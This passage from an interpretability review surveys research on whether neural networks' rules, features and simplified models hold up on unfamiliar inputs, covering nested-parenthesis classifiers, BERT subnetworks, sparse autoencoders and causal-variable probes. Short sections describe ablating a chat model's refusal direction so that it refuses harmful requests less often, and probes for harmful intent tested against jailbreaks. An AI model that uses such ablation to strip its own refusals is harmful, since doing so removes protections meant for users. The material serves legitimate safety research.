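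Each network's score was the percentage of unfamiliar strings it classified as the nested rule does. The nested rule rejects all of these strings, so rejecting every string scores 100% and accepting every string scores 0%. Sixty-six networks scored 0%, and 28 scored at least 90%, including three that scored 100%. In some cases, changing only the starting weights or the order of the training examples moved the score by more than 90 percentage points.

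When Li and colleagues plotted the networks by the similarity of their answers, they saw three clusters, one for each rule. They take this as evidence that networks either follow a rule or don't, with little in between. That fits the one-layer networks well but the deeper ones less well, since roughly 130 of the 180 deeper networks scored above the equal-count group but below 90%. Many of them may follow the nested rule unreliably, or mix rules.

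Depth strongly affected which rule a network learned. No one-layer network learned the nested rule, and two-layer networks tended towards it more than three-layer ones did. Weight decay pushed two-layer networks towards the nested rule and the others towards equal-count, so its effect was not always to push networks towards a single "simplest" rule.

### A rule that shows only on unfamiliar strings

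The first-symbol cluster contains 18 networks, all from the 30 with one layer and no weight decay. Their answers to individual unfamiliar strings were nearly identical from one network to the next, so they weren't guessing, even though their score of about 55% was close to what guessing would produce.

Of all strings with ten opening and ten closing parentheses, half begin with a closing parenthesis and so can't be properly nested. Since one in eleven of all the strings is properly nested, ten in eleven are improperly nested. The first-symbol rule, which rejects any string that begins with a closing parenthesis, therefore rejects 1/2 divided by 10/11, or 55%, of the improperly nested strings.

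The first symbol alone can't account for these networks' answers on familiar strings, so Li and colleagues suggest that the rule comes from a vestigial circuit. This circuit would have helped early in training, and the network would later have learned to suppress it, but only on familiar strings. In support of this, one-layer networks that ended up with the equal-count rule often passed through a stage in which they scored about 55% on unfamiliar strings while already classifying familiar ones almost perfectly. With weight decay, which tends to remove unneeded circuits, every one-layer network ended up with the equal-count rule. This is fairly good evidence about where the rule came from, but it is based on the networks' behaviour, so the circuit itself remains a hypothesis.

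However, a single rule could produce these answers without any suppression. The rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and begins with an opening one. Every properly nested string begins with an opening parenthesis, so the rule makes no mistakes on familiar strings. The unfamiliar strings all have equal counts, so the rule accepts those that begin with an opening parenthesis and rejects the rest.

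A network could implement this rule by adding up evidence. The following formula is an invented example, not one found in a network:

score = 0.5 + f − 4d

Here f is 1 if the string begins with an opening parenthesis and −1 if it begins with a closing one, and d is the difference between the two counts. The network accepts the string if the score is above 0. A properly nested string scores 1.5. The training strings all have even length, so if the counts differ, they differ by at least 2, and the score is −6.5 or lower. An unfamiliar string scores 1.5 or −0.5, depending on its first symbol.

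Without f, the formula still classifies every familiar string correctly, but it accepts every unfamiliar one, and its score on them falls from about 55% to 0%. Ablations on familiar data can therefore miss a component that determines the answer on new data.

### Heads that track nesting

Li and colleagues also looked for signs of the nested rule in the networks' attention. They call a position a violation if, by that point, the closing parentheses outnumber the opening ones. In `())(`, only the third position is a violation. An attention head tracks nesting on a string if every violation gets more attention from the end of the string than every other position does, or if every violation gets less. They counted a head as hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the strings that contained both kinds of position.

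Nearly all of these heads were of two types. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations. Sign-matching heads attend to violations if the last position is a violation, and to the other positions if it isn't. Among networks with a hierarchical head on familiar strings, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% only the violation-detecting type and 8% both.

About 23% of the heads that tracked nesting on familiar strings no longer did so reliably on unfamiliar ones. Among the sign-matching heads, 25% consistently attended to violations in unfamiliar strings. They should have attended to positions that aren't violations, because an unfamiliar string always ends with equal counts and so its last position is never a violation.

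The heads' behaviour on familiar strings doesn't settle whether this is a change of role. Every familiar string that contains a violation has unequal counts of opening and closing parentheses, so it ends with a surplus of one or the other. On these strings, "attend to violations if the string ends with a surplus of closing parentheses" and "attend to violations unless it ends with a surplus of opening ones" describe the same behaviour. The two rules differ only when the counts are equal, so the heads that seemed to switch may have followed the second rule all along.

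Li and colleagues tested what the heads contribute by flattening the attention in every head, so that each position attended equally to everything before it. This lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but often changed accuracy substantially on unfamiliar ones. The correlation between the two effects was only 0.24. They suggest that networks may contain backup circuits that compensate for the damage on familiar strings but become unreliable on others. The formula above shows that the same pattern can arise without backup circuits if the ablated part never determines the answer on familiar strings.

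Flattening the heads made the answers follow the nested rule less closely in networks whose heads detected violations on unfamiliar strings, but more closely in networks with sign-matching heads on those strings. The networks with sign-matching heads were, however, more likely to follow the nested rule in the first place. Flattening all the heads at once is an imprecise test, but flattening one head at a time, or replacing its attention with an average pattern, had the same effects, though they were usually smaller.

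Sign-matching heads can be a sign of the nested rule even if they hinder it, because the correlation compares different networks, while the ablation changes one network. Li and colleagues suggest that training that produces the nested rule may also tend to produce these heads as a side effect, or that the heads malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They doubt that the heads are vestigial, because weight decay made the heads more common.

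The hindrance appears only when heads are sorted by behaviour on unfamiliar strings. When Li and colleagues sorted them by behaviour on familiar strings, which is all a forecaster would have, flattening tended to lower the nested score for both types of head. Some of the heads that match signs on familiar strings detect violations on unfamiliar ones, which may explain part of the difference.

### Judging an interpretation by its predictions

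Li and colleagues argue that we should judge interpretations partly by whether they predict behaviour on unseen inputs, even if the structures they identify don't cause that behaviour. They compare this to genetics, where studies have linked red hair to painkiller tolerance without editing any genes. They call their position instrumentalist, meaning that they value a scientific concept for the predictions it supports and leave open whether it describes a real mechanism.

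The predictions were fairly accurate. Among the 180 deeper networks, 96% of those with a hierarchical head on familiar strings scored above 50% on unfamiliar ones. Only 68% of the networks that scored above 50% had such a head, which means many networks followed the nested rule without a detectable one.

They also tested predictions on networks left out of the analysis. They scored each predictor by the probability that it ranks a random network from the nested cluster above a random one from outside it, so guessing scores 0.5.

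| Information used | Held-back networks with familiar settings | Networks with a new combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

With familiar settings, predictions based only on how a network had been trained could be more accurate than predictions based on its internals. Examining the internals became more useful when the settings were new, although those predictions also became less accurate. A correlation alone gives no reason to expect that it will hold when training changes, which is one argument for also finding the cause.

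A second task used English sentences and somewhat larger networks, with about 19 million parameters. The networks had to turn sentences like "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" into questions. In training, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gave the same result as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". The first rule's question begins with "Doesn't", and the second rule's begins with "Does".

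Of 79 networks, 59 had an early attention head that consistently attended to the main clause's auxiliary on familiar sentences. The reported accuracy figures imply that about 45 of these 59 mostly used the main-clause rule on unfamiliar sentences, compared with about 8 of the other 20. Ablating the heads had almost no effect on either kind of sentence. So the heads helped predict which networks used the rule here too, but they neither supported nor hindered it. Li and colleagues describe the hindering heads found elsewhere as proof that such cases exist, not as a general result.

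Both tasks are artificial, and the researchers knew the rules beforehand. To learn which signs to trust, researchers using this method also need many comparable networks whose answers on unfamiliar inputs are already known. Such a set of networks usually doesn't exist for a single large language model.

### Several subnetworks in one network

If a trained network contained several complete rules, unfamiliar inputs might make it use a different one. Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, looked for such rules inside BERT, an early transformer language model that they trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A network can do well on this task by answering "yes" whenever the sentences share most of their words. But this shortcut would wrongly treat "The president advised the doctor" as following from "The doctor advised the president".

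Bhaskar and colleagues searched for subnetworks that kept half of BERT's components and matched its answers as closely as possible. They ran the search twelve times with different random seeds. Every subnetwork came within 3 points of the full network's accuracy on familiar examples, but their accuracy varied widely on sentences designed to defeat the shortcut. One type of test pairs "If the artist slept, the actor ran" with "The actor ran", which doesn't follow from it. On these pairs, the full network was right 33% of the time and the subnetworks between 4.1% and 50.2%.

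Different subnetworks also did well on different types of sentence. The one that scored 50.2% on the "if" sentences scored 19.5% on sentences with subject and object swapped, while another scored 18.0% on the "if" sentences and 41.4% on the swapped ones. The full network scored 86.7% on the swapped sentences. Agreement with the full network on familiar examples was therefore a poor guide to which subnetwork, if any, described it on unfamiliar ones.

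Bhaskar and colleagues found evidence against the explanation that BERT contained separate subnetworks for separate rules and that training gradually favoured one of them. If that were right, subnetworks that follow the shortcut should share few parts with those that do better. But nine attention heads appeared in every subnetwork, including those that followed the shortcut almost completely. Earlier studies of small networks also suggest that the network should need fewer components once training has settled on the better rule. Instead, as BERT improved on the difficult sentences during training, the smallest subnetwork that could match its performance on them grew.

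Four of the nine heads attend to words that appear in both sentences, which is the information the shortcut needs. Ablating three of the nine heads reduced BERT's accuracy on the swapped sentences from 86.7% to 3.6%, although we might expect removing these heads to help on difficult sentences. Accuracy on familiar examples fell only from 83.3% to 80.4%.

Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the nine heads form a "heuristic core". These heads compute simple features, which heads that develop later use to handle harder cases. This makes sense for the swapped sentences, since a network has to match the repeated words before it can detect that they have changed places. It also suggests how a network could fall back on a shortcut without switching to a separate mechanism. If the later heads fail to respond to a new type of sentence, only the core's contribution is left.

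The small networks described earlier, which either copied a token or recalled a memorised answer, used largely separate components for the two rules, so neither arrangement is universal. Bhaskar and colleagues found similar results in GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, but warn that models with 7 billion or more parameters may generalise differently.

### Assigning different algorithms to different inputs

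Even on familiar inputs, a single simple algorithm often only partly describes a network. Suppose 70% of interchange interventions on a network produce the outputs the algorithm predicts. The algorithm may be right about some inputs and wrong about others, or roughly right about all of them, and the overall score doesn't show which.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) used an early method for finding the inputs on which a network follows a proposed algorithm exactly. It treats each input as a point on a graph and links two points if patching in either direction gives the answer the algorithm predicts. It takes the largest group of inputs that are all linked to each other as the domain on which the algorithm holds exactly. This standard is strict because one failed intervention keeps two inputs out of the same group.

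Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, relaxed the standard by allowing several algorithms. Their method divides the inputs into groups and assigns an algorithm to each. For each input, only the intermediate variables of its group's algorithm are active.

Researchers trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10, then intervened on its activations to test how it computes the sum. The first few layers store the three numbers separately, and the last layer holds the complete sum. In between, no single description fits well. In layer 7, for instance, interventions that treat X + Y as a stored subtotal work for some inputs, while interventions that treat the numbers as separate work for others.

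Pîslar and colleagues define the strength of a combined description as the share of inputs to which it assigns an algorithm with some internal structure. The remaining inputs get a trivial algorithm whose only intermediate value is the complete sum, so it gives no information about how the network reached that sum. Allowing more errors lets a description cover more inputs. On a second task, judging whether logical expressions were true, single algorithms covered at most half of the 64 inputs without error. One combination of two algorithms covered 75% and another 88%. When the researchers accepted a success rate of 80%, single algorithms covered every input, so combining them did not help.

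These results show that one description doesn't always fit every input at a given layer, but they don't show that the network adds in different ways on different inputs. A network could follow the same steps on every input but complete the first addition a layer earlier for some of them. Pîslar and colleagues describe the candidates as different points in one computation.

The method is also of little use for predicting behavior on new inputs. Its search lists which inputs belong to which group but gives no general rule for assigning others, so it makes no prediction for a sum that includes 11. It scores each algorithm only on interventions between inputs in the same group, so it does not specify what should happen when a state from one group is patched into another.

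### Arithmetic by thousands of narrow rules

Larger language models may rely on far more than two or three rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama3-8B completes prompts such as "226 − 68 =". A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, and MLP blocks in the second half of the network then produce the answer.

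Within those blocks, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to reproduce most of the network's performance on each type of calculation. Each neuron tends to respond to a simple pattern. One becomes active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a property of one of the inputs, such as whether the first number is even.

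These rules are too weak to give an answer unless they are combined. Suppose that for 226 − 68, one neuron favours answers from 150 to 180, another favours 140 to 165, and a third favours answers ending in 8. Only 158, the correct answer, fits all three.

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to a recognisable type of pattern, then tested the matches by ablation. When they ablated all the neurons of one type, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on prompts where the pattern applied, and by less on other prompts. It didn't fall further because several other types supported the same answer. They also chose neurons separately for each prompt. Ablating only those whose patterns should apply to the prompt lowered accuracy much more than ablating the same number of other important neurons.

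They also compared prompts that the network got right with prompts that it got wrong. When the network was wrong, the rules gave less total support to the correct answer, because some neurons supported the wrong numbers or stayed inactive when they should have responded. The failures weren't due to a lack of applicable rules, since the prompts it got wrong had slightly more applicable rules on average.

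Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and contrast it with both a robust algorithm and memorisation. It is much more compact than a table of answers: about 3,200 neurons handle addition, but there are about half a million sums of two whole numbers with a total of at most 1,000. Unlike column-by-column addition, the rules aren't guaranteed to work on numbers beyond the ranges they cover. The experiments don't test this directly, because they only used numbers up to 1,000, which the model represents as single tokens.

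They reported similar results for three other models, including Llama3-70B, which is almost nine times as large, so the finding isn't limited to the smallest models. But all four models treat several digits as one token, and a model that processes digits one at a time might learn a procedure closer to column addition. More training on arithmetic might also change the result.

A network that adds using a bag of heuristics switches rules, in one sense, even on familiar inputs. The neurons that matter for 12 + 5 may be largely different from those that matter for 640 + 220. If each set of active neurons counts as an algorithm, the network uses a great many. But we can also describe one procedure for all these sums, in which each active neuron adds support to certain answers and the network gives the answer with the most support.

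### A new algorithm, or one algorithm with a branch?

If a network follows rule A on some inputs and rule B on others, it also follows the single rule "use A on the first kind and B on the second". The combined models of Pîslar and colleagues have this form. Such a rule always exists because the weights are fixed, so the input must determine whether the network uses A or B.

If an algorithm can branch on any condition, no network ever changes its algorithm. In the extreme case, the combined algorithm has a separate branch for every input and is only a table of answers. Pîslar and colleagues' measure of strength doesn't prevent this, because it counts the inputs covered but ignores how long a description the groups of inputs need. A branch explains something only if we can state its condition briefly and identify where the network computes it.

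The networks that copied or recalled depending on a cue nearly meet this standard. The condition is short, both cues appear in training, and the network must detect the cue to choose correctly. If patching in the internal state for the other cue also changed which rule the network followed, "one algorithm with a branch" would be a good description. Researchers could have found both branches on familiar data, so a network that used one of them on a new prompt wouldn't be changing its algorithm in any worrying sense.

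It is harder to justify the claim that a network has a branch that no training example takes. For the first-symbol networks, a simpler explanation is that they check both the parenthesis counts and the first symbol on every string. They would then use the same rule on familiar and unfamiliar strings, and "it counts" would be an incomplete description of that rule. The alternative is that they count parentheses on familiar strings and look at the first symbol if the counts are equal but the nesting is wrong. To do this, a one-layer network would have to recognise improper nesting, and no one-layer network showed any sign of tracking nesting.

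This fits Christiano's argument that behaviour on a new input must come from mechanisms that already ran in training. But the argument offers limited reassurance, because the first-symbol check could run on every training string without ever changing an answer. Someone who concluded from familiar strings that the network only counts would wrongly predict that it accepts `))((`, whether or not we say the algorithm changed.

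Researchers could test the two readings using only familiar strings. They could take two with unequal counts, such as `((()` and `))()`, and patch the internal signal for the first symbol from one into the other. The network should reject the string either way, but its score should change if it adds up evidence as in the invented formula. Such a change would show that the first-symbol check is active on familiar strings. An unchanged score would be less informative, because a network could check both conditions but ignore the first symbol whenever the counts differ.

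## Do learned features and simplified models keep their meaning on new data?

To claim that a network counts parentheses, researchers have to identify some internal state as the count. They have several tools for this and usually fit each one to activations from a single dataset.

One tool is a direction in activation space, chosen so that some property increases along it. Clustering groups similar activations and treats each group as a single state. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a property of the input from the activations. A dictionary is a large set of directions, called features, learned without labels.

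Researchers often build dictionaries with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They run the network on a chosen dataset and record the activations at one layer. The SAE's encoder converts each activation vector h into a long list of feature strengths z, most of which are 0. Its decoder then approximates the original vector as

ĥ = Wz + b

where each column of W is one feature's direction and b is a constant vector. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, describe this as a sparse, linear reconstruction. Training reduces the error in ĥ together with a penalty, traditionally the sum of the feature strengths, that keeps most of them at 0. A property that rarely occurs in the chosen dataset has little effect on the total error, so the SAE may have no feature for it.

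Like the maps used in causal abstraction, any of these tools can stop working on new data even if the network still works the same way. Only a change in the network's own representation is a reason to suspect that its algorithm has changed.

### A neuron with three meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried to interpret neurons in BERT's last layer by finding the sentences that activated each one most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about what a song meant. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with the date of an event, and those from novels described someone taking out an object, such as a document or a walkie-talkie.

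The neuron computed the same function of the input each time. The tool failed to capture that function in any of the three descriptions, because each covers only the highest-scoring sentences in one dataset.

Many other neurons behaved similarly. Pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of the random sets. But neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. The sentences furthest along a randomly chosen direction also shared a pattern 82% of the time, so a clear pattern was not evidence that a neuron had a special role.

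Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's activation space. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other. Each dataset also occupies its own region of that space, so the furthest sentences differ between datasets.

Some associations between neurons and words did carry over across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each dataset into five bands by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the bands. Within a single dataset, it did so for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. Only about 1.6% of pairs showed the same trend in all four datasets, but that is still far more than expected by chance.

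Interpreting a neuron by its effect on the output may hold up better on new data. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that each promote a specific next token, and suggests that their role should depend less on the dataset. The prompts that activated these neurons most came from at least two kinds of text. A neuron whose strongest activations all come from one kind of text could still appear to have a meaning that doesn't hold on other text.

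### Simplified networks that match brackets

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) measured the problem by replacing part of a network with a simplified version and comparing the resulting predictions with the original network's.

Their main networks were two-layer transformers that predicted the next symbol in properly nested strings, with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. To predict the correct closing bracket, a network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The trained networks seemed to do this by computing the nesting depth at each position in the first layer, then attending to the latest opening bracket at the current depth in the second.

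An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each available position, and attends most to the best match. Friedman and colleagues used 1,000 training strings to simplify the second layer's keys and queries in two ways. One kept only the few directions that account for most of the vectors' size, and the other replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster. They also tried a simplification that needs no data, which gives all the attention to the best match.

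The simplified network, which kept only four of the 32 dimensions, made nearly all the same predictions as the original on strings whose arrangement of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified network often made different predictions.

This result holds even on inputs from the training distribution. Nearly every fresh string from that distribution has a new arrangement, and the results on fresh strings were almost identical to those on long strings with new arrangements. The strings with familiar arrangements were unusually short, at most 30 symbols, so the four-dimensional version seemed faithful partly because the test was easy.

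Deeper nesting was a true OOD test, and the original network's accuracy fell to about 75% on it. An eight-dimensional version failed in some cases at depths 11 and 12 where the original succeeded, so fitted versions like this one make the network appear to generalise worse than it does. The version with all-or-nothing attention makes it appear to generalise better than it does. This version closely matched the original on all the other tests but was slightly more accurate on the deeper strings, where the original could attend most to the right bracket and still answer wrongly because it also attended to others.

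The fitted simplified versions seem to preserve coarse information about depth, especially whether it is odd or even, but lose some of the detail. As an extreme case, suppose a network represented only whether the depth was odd or even. After `([]`, the depth is 1 and the latest opening bracket at an odd depth is `(`, so the network would correctly predict `)`. After `([{}]`, the depth is again 1, but the latest opening bracket at an odd depth is `{`, so the network would wrongly predict `}`. The simplified versions kept more information than this, but when they attended to the wrong position, it was typically an even number of places from the right one.

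The original network's near-perfect accuracy on new arrangements suggests that its representation still worked and that the simplification had removed something the network needed. Fitting the simplification to more varied strings might help, but Friedman and colleagues point out that a feature can be important for generalisation and still account for little of the variation between activations. A method that keeps only the directions with the most variation could then discard that feature, whatever dataset it is fitted to.

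Both kinds of failure may occur on deeper strings. The network's vectors for the new depths lay roughly where we would expect from the vectors for familiar depths, but they were less clearly separated, so the network's own representation had become less precise. The simplified versions may also have missed directions that the network used for the new depths.

### Where the gap is large or absent

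Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger networks that predicted the next character of computer code. They trained these networks on Java and simplified one attention head at a time. When the original network was right, the simplified version agreed with it more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go.

The gap was small when the network had to predict spaces and Java keywords, which often depend on nearby text, and larger for closing brackets and repeated names. The largest effect came from a head that seemed to act as an induction head, copying words from earlier in the function. Reducing its keys and queries from 64 dimensions to 16 left agreement on repeated words at 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages.

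Unfamiliar inputs didn't always produce a gap. There was no clear gap on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket to close. There was also no clear gap in a network that translated instructions such as "turn thrice" into sequences of actions, when it was tested on instructions that combined the verb "jump" with other words for the first time. Earlier research on similar networks found that the vector for "jump" was close to those for other verbs. If that was also true here, the simplification would already have covered the internal states that the new instructions produced.

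### The missing refusal direction

An SAE can also miss a direction that researchers already know is important. One such direction in chat models is the refusal direction, the difference between average activations for harmful and harmless instructions. Removing it from the activations makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024) compares two SAEs trained on the same layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. One was trained on general web text and the other on conversations with chatbots. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on 400 million tokens.

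A single feature from the chat SAE approximated the refusal direction at least as well as a combination of 32 features from the web-text SAE. The chat feature was mostly active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The closest web-text feature seemed to respond to mentions of harm in general, including words such as "bomb". Removing the chat feature's direction prevented more refusals than removing the web-text feature's, and slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself.

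This would have been hard to predict from the overall quality scores. On chat data, the web-text SAE explained 75% of the variation in activations, and the chat SAE explained 81%.

Here the tool missed a representation that had not changed, since both SAEs analysed the same network and the refusal direction was there all along. An SAE trained on the base model (Qwen before its chat training) with chat data also reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with web text.

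They trained only one SAE for each combination of model and dataset, so chance may have contributed to their results. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compared large SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. In one case, on a layer of Llama 3 8B, the SAEs shared only 30% of their features. SAEs can also miss features on familiar data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of those features.

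### Probes on new jailbreaks

If a dictionary separated a network's real concepts, a probe using only a few of its features might generalise well, because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by training probes to detect harmful intent in prompts. Their OOD test used new jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get past a model's safety training. Probes that used SAE features did worse than linear probes on the raw activations.

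The SAE probes did help the team find accidental patterns in the training data, which they then removed. The linear probes also benefited from the cleaner data, which may have made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could identify such patterns similarly well. They also report in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that SAE probes didn't consistently beat other methods in difficult conditions.

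The linear probes' success suggests that the network still represented harmful intent on the new jailbreaks, in roughly the same direction as before, but it doesn't show that the network used that direction to produce its answer. Smith and colleagues suggest that the SAEs may have failed to learn the concept. Alternatively, the network may have no single concept of harmful intent, and the linear probe may combine many other concepts.

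The interpretability researcher Sam Marks argues that these experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a small set of sensible concepts, rather than how well SAEs decompose a network. Even with a perfect dictionary, he argues, a probe restricted to a few features might generalise no better than an ordinary one. That seems right, so a disappointing result from an SAE probe isn't enough to show that the dictionary is missing a feature.

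Other SAE features have also transferred unreliably. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* examined features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question is answerable, and found that they performed inconsistently on other kinds of question. Within a single kind of question, probes on the residual stream did better than the SAE features.

### Realigning a dictionary

If the problem is that the dictionary fits new activations poorly, researchers might be able to adjust it instead of training a new one. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure the poor fit and correct it.

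They find the r directions in which activations on the new data are largest overall, and the r main directions of the dictionary. If P_new and P_dict are the matrices that project a vector onto these two sets of directions, the "faithfulness gap" is

Δ = ‖P_new − P_dict‖

where the bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Suppose r is 1 and all the new activations lie on a line 30 degrees from the dictionary's direction. Δ is then √2 × sin 30°, or about 0.71, and projecting the activations onto the dictionary's direction loses a quarter of their squared length.

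More generally, let E be the average squared length lost by using the dictionary's directions instead of the best r directions for the new data. Lim and colleagues prove that

(γ/2)Δ² ≤ E ≤ (β/2)Δ²

where γ and β depend on how unevenly the activations are spread across directions. A larger gap therefore puts a higher minimum on the loss, as long as γ is above 0.

A correction called the Geometry-Adaptive Explainer first rotates the dictionary so that its main directions match those of the new data. It then refits the decoder to about 2,000 unlabelled activations while penalising large departures from the rotated dictionary. The encoder stays the same, so each input still activates the same features with the same strengths.

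Lim and colleagues tested this on SAEs and on transcoders, which are similar but reconstruct an MLP block's output from its input. To measure causal faithfulness, they ablated the 32 most important features and recorded how much the network's output score fell, on a normalised scale. A larger fall means the features account for more of the output. The table shows the results for transcoders before and after the correction.

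| New data | GPT-2 small, before | GPT-2 small, after | Pythia-1.4B, before | Pythia-1.4B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent web text | 1.02 | 1.49 | 1.09 | 1.35 |
| Financial filings | 1.03 | 1.62 | 0.83 | 1.65 |
| Prompts that induce false answers | 0.74 | 0.96 | 1.02 | 1.69 |

The correction took less than three seconds for either model, and it scored higher in the table than transcoders retrained on the new data. Retraining from scratch lowered the score for GPT-2 from 0.74 to 0.53 on the prompts that induce false answers. The correction helped an SAE on Llama-3.1-8B much less, raising its score from 0.789 to 0.794.

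Closing the gap doesn't by itself make the explanation more faithful. On GPT-2 with the prompts that induce false answers, rotation alone reduced the gap from 7.63 to 0, but the ablation score fell from 0.74 to 0.44. Refitting the decoder without rotating it first left a gap of 5.88 and raised the score to 0.85. Using both steps left a gap of 1.59 and gave the highest score, 0.96.

The correction can also change what a feature means. In one example, Lim and colleagues took the three most important features for a prompt that GPT-2 should complete with "American". Before the correction, the features together favoured unrelated words over nationalities by 0.55. Afterwards, they favoured nationalities by 1.39, although their strengths on the prompt had not changed. Researchers who labelled the features on familiar data would therefore need to recheck the labels.

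### Has the concept moved, or is it just more common?

Lim and colleagues describe new data as rotating the set of directions that the network actively uses, but this set can rotate without any change in how the network represents a concept. Suppose a layer always stores information about sport along one axis and information about finance along another. Activations vary mostly along the sport axis on sports news, and mostly along the finance axis on financial filings. If r is 1, Δ has its largest possible value, √2, even though neither axis has changed. A dictionary fitted to sports news would miss finance because finance was rare in that data.

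Δ would also be √2 if the network moved one concept from the first axis to the second. The measure therefore can't show whether the representation changed or the tool was too narrow. A successful correction can't show this either, because refitting could help in both cases.

To tell them apart, researchers could label examples of the same concept in both datasets and estimate its direction separately in each. Similar directions would suggest that the representation hasn't moved, but different directions would be harder to interpret because they can have similar effects. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that several kinds of refusal have different directions, but that pushing a model's activations along any of them increases refusals in much the same way.

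Researchers should therefore also compare the directions' effects on the network. If changing activations along the old direction still has the expected effect when the network processes new inputs, later layers still respond to that direction. If only the new direction has that effect, the network probably stores the concept differently on those inputs.

Biderman and colleagues recommend testing on inputs changed in controlled ways that preserve the proposed mechanism but break competing shortcuts. If the network still succeeds on these inputs and the simplified version fails, as with the new bracket arrangements, the simplification is the more likely cause. If the network's accuracy also falls, as it did with deeper nesting, researchers need to examine the network's representation before attributing the failure to the simplification.

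## Can knowing the mechanism on familiar data predict behaviour on unfamiliar data?

If an algorithm describes a network on familiar inputs, researchers can check whether the network still computes the algorithm's intermediate results on a new input, and use that to predict whether the network's answer is right. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, using algorithms that earlier studies had proposed and checked.

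One task is to judge whether an item's price is within a range. In a familiar prompt, the range might be $5 to $10 and the price $3. The proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables. P is true if the price is above the lower bound, and Q is true if it is below the upper bound. The answer is "yes" if both are true.

In the new prompts, a lira sign replaces every dollar sign. The right answers don't change, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the main model in the study, falls from 96% to 91% accuracy. The aim is to tell which of the model's answers to the lira prompts are wrong.

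### Counterfactual simulation and value probing

Counterfactual simulation patches internal states from a new prompt into runs on familiar ones. It has four steps:

1. Collect a verified set of familiar prompts that the network answers correctly.
2. Run distributed alignment search on pairs of these prompts to find the directions that store P and the directions that store Q.
3. Run the network on the new prompt, and copy its state along P's directions into runs on several verified prompts.
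4. Work out what the algorithm would answer after each patch, and record how often the network gives that answer. Then do the same for Q.

Suppose the new prompt gives a price of 7 lira and a range of 4 to 9 lira, so P is true. In the verified prompt about the $3 item, P is false and Q is true, so the network answers "no". Patching in P from the lira prompt should make both variables true and change the answer to "yes". If the answer stays "no", the network may not have computed P for the lira prompt, or it may have stored P in a different form. The more often the patches have the predicted effect, the more confidently we can predict that the network answered the lira prompt correctly.

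Value probing takes less computation because it needs no patching once researchers have found P's directions. They train a linear classifier on the verified prompts to read P's value from those directions, apply it to the new prompt's state, and use its confidence as the forecast. A state close to the boundary between "true" and "false" gets a low score. When a variable has only two values, a linear classifier becomes more confident the further a state is from the boundary, so a very unusual state can get a high score, although Huang and colleagues suggest that states outside the familiar range might also get low scores.

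### From dollars to lira

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two common ones, confidence and a correctness probe. Confidence is the probability the network assigned to its own output. A correctness probe is trained to tell right answers from wrong ones, so unlike the two new methods, it needs examples of wrong answers.

The table gives each method's AUC-ROC, which is the probability that it ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5.

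| Method | Dollars | Lira |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the first output tokens | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Correctness probe on the last prompt token | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Correctness probe on the causal variables | 0.955 | 0.693 |
| Value probing | 0.888 | 0.777 |
| Counterfactual simulation, comparing the first output tokens | 0.790 | 0.624 |
| Counterfactual simulation, comparing the extracted answers | 0.907 | 0.856 |

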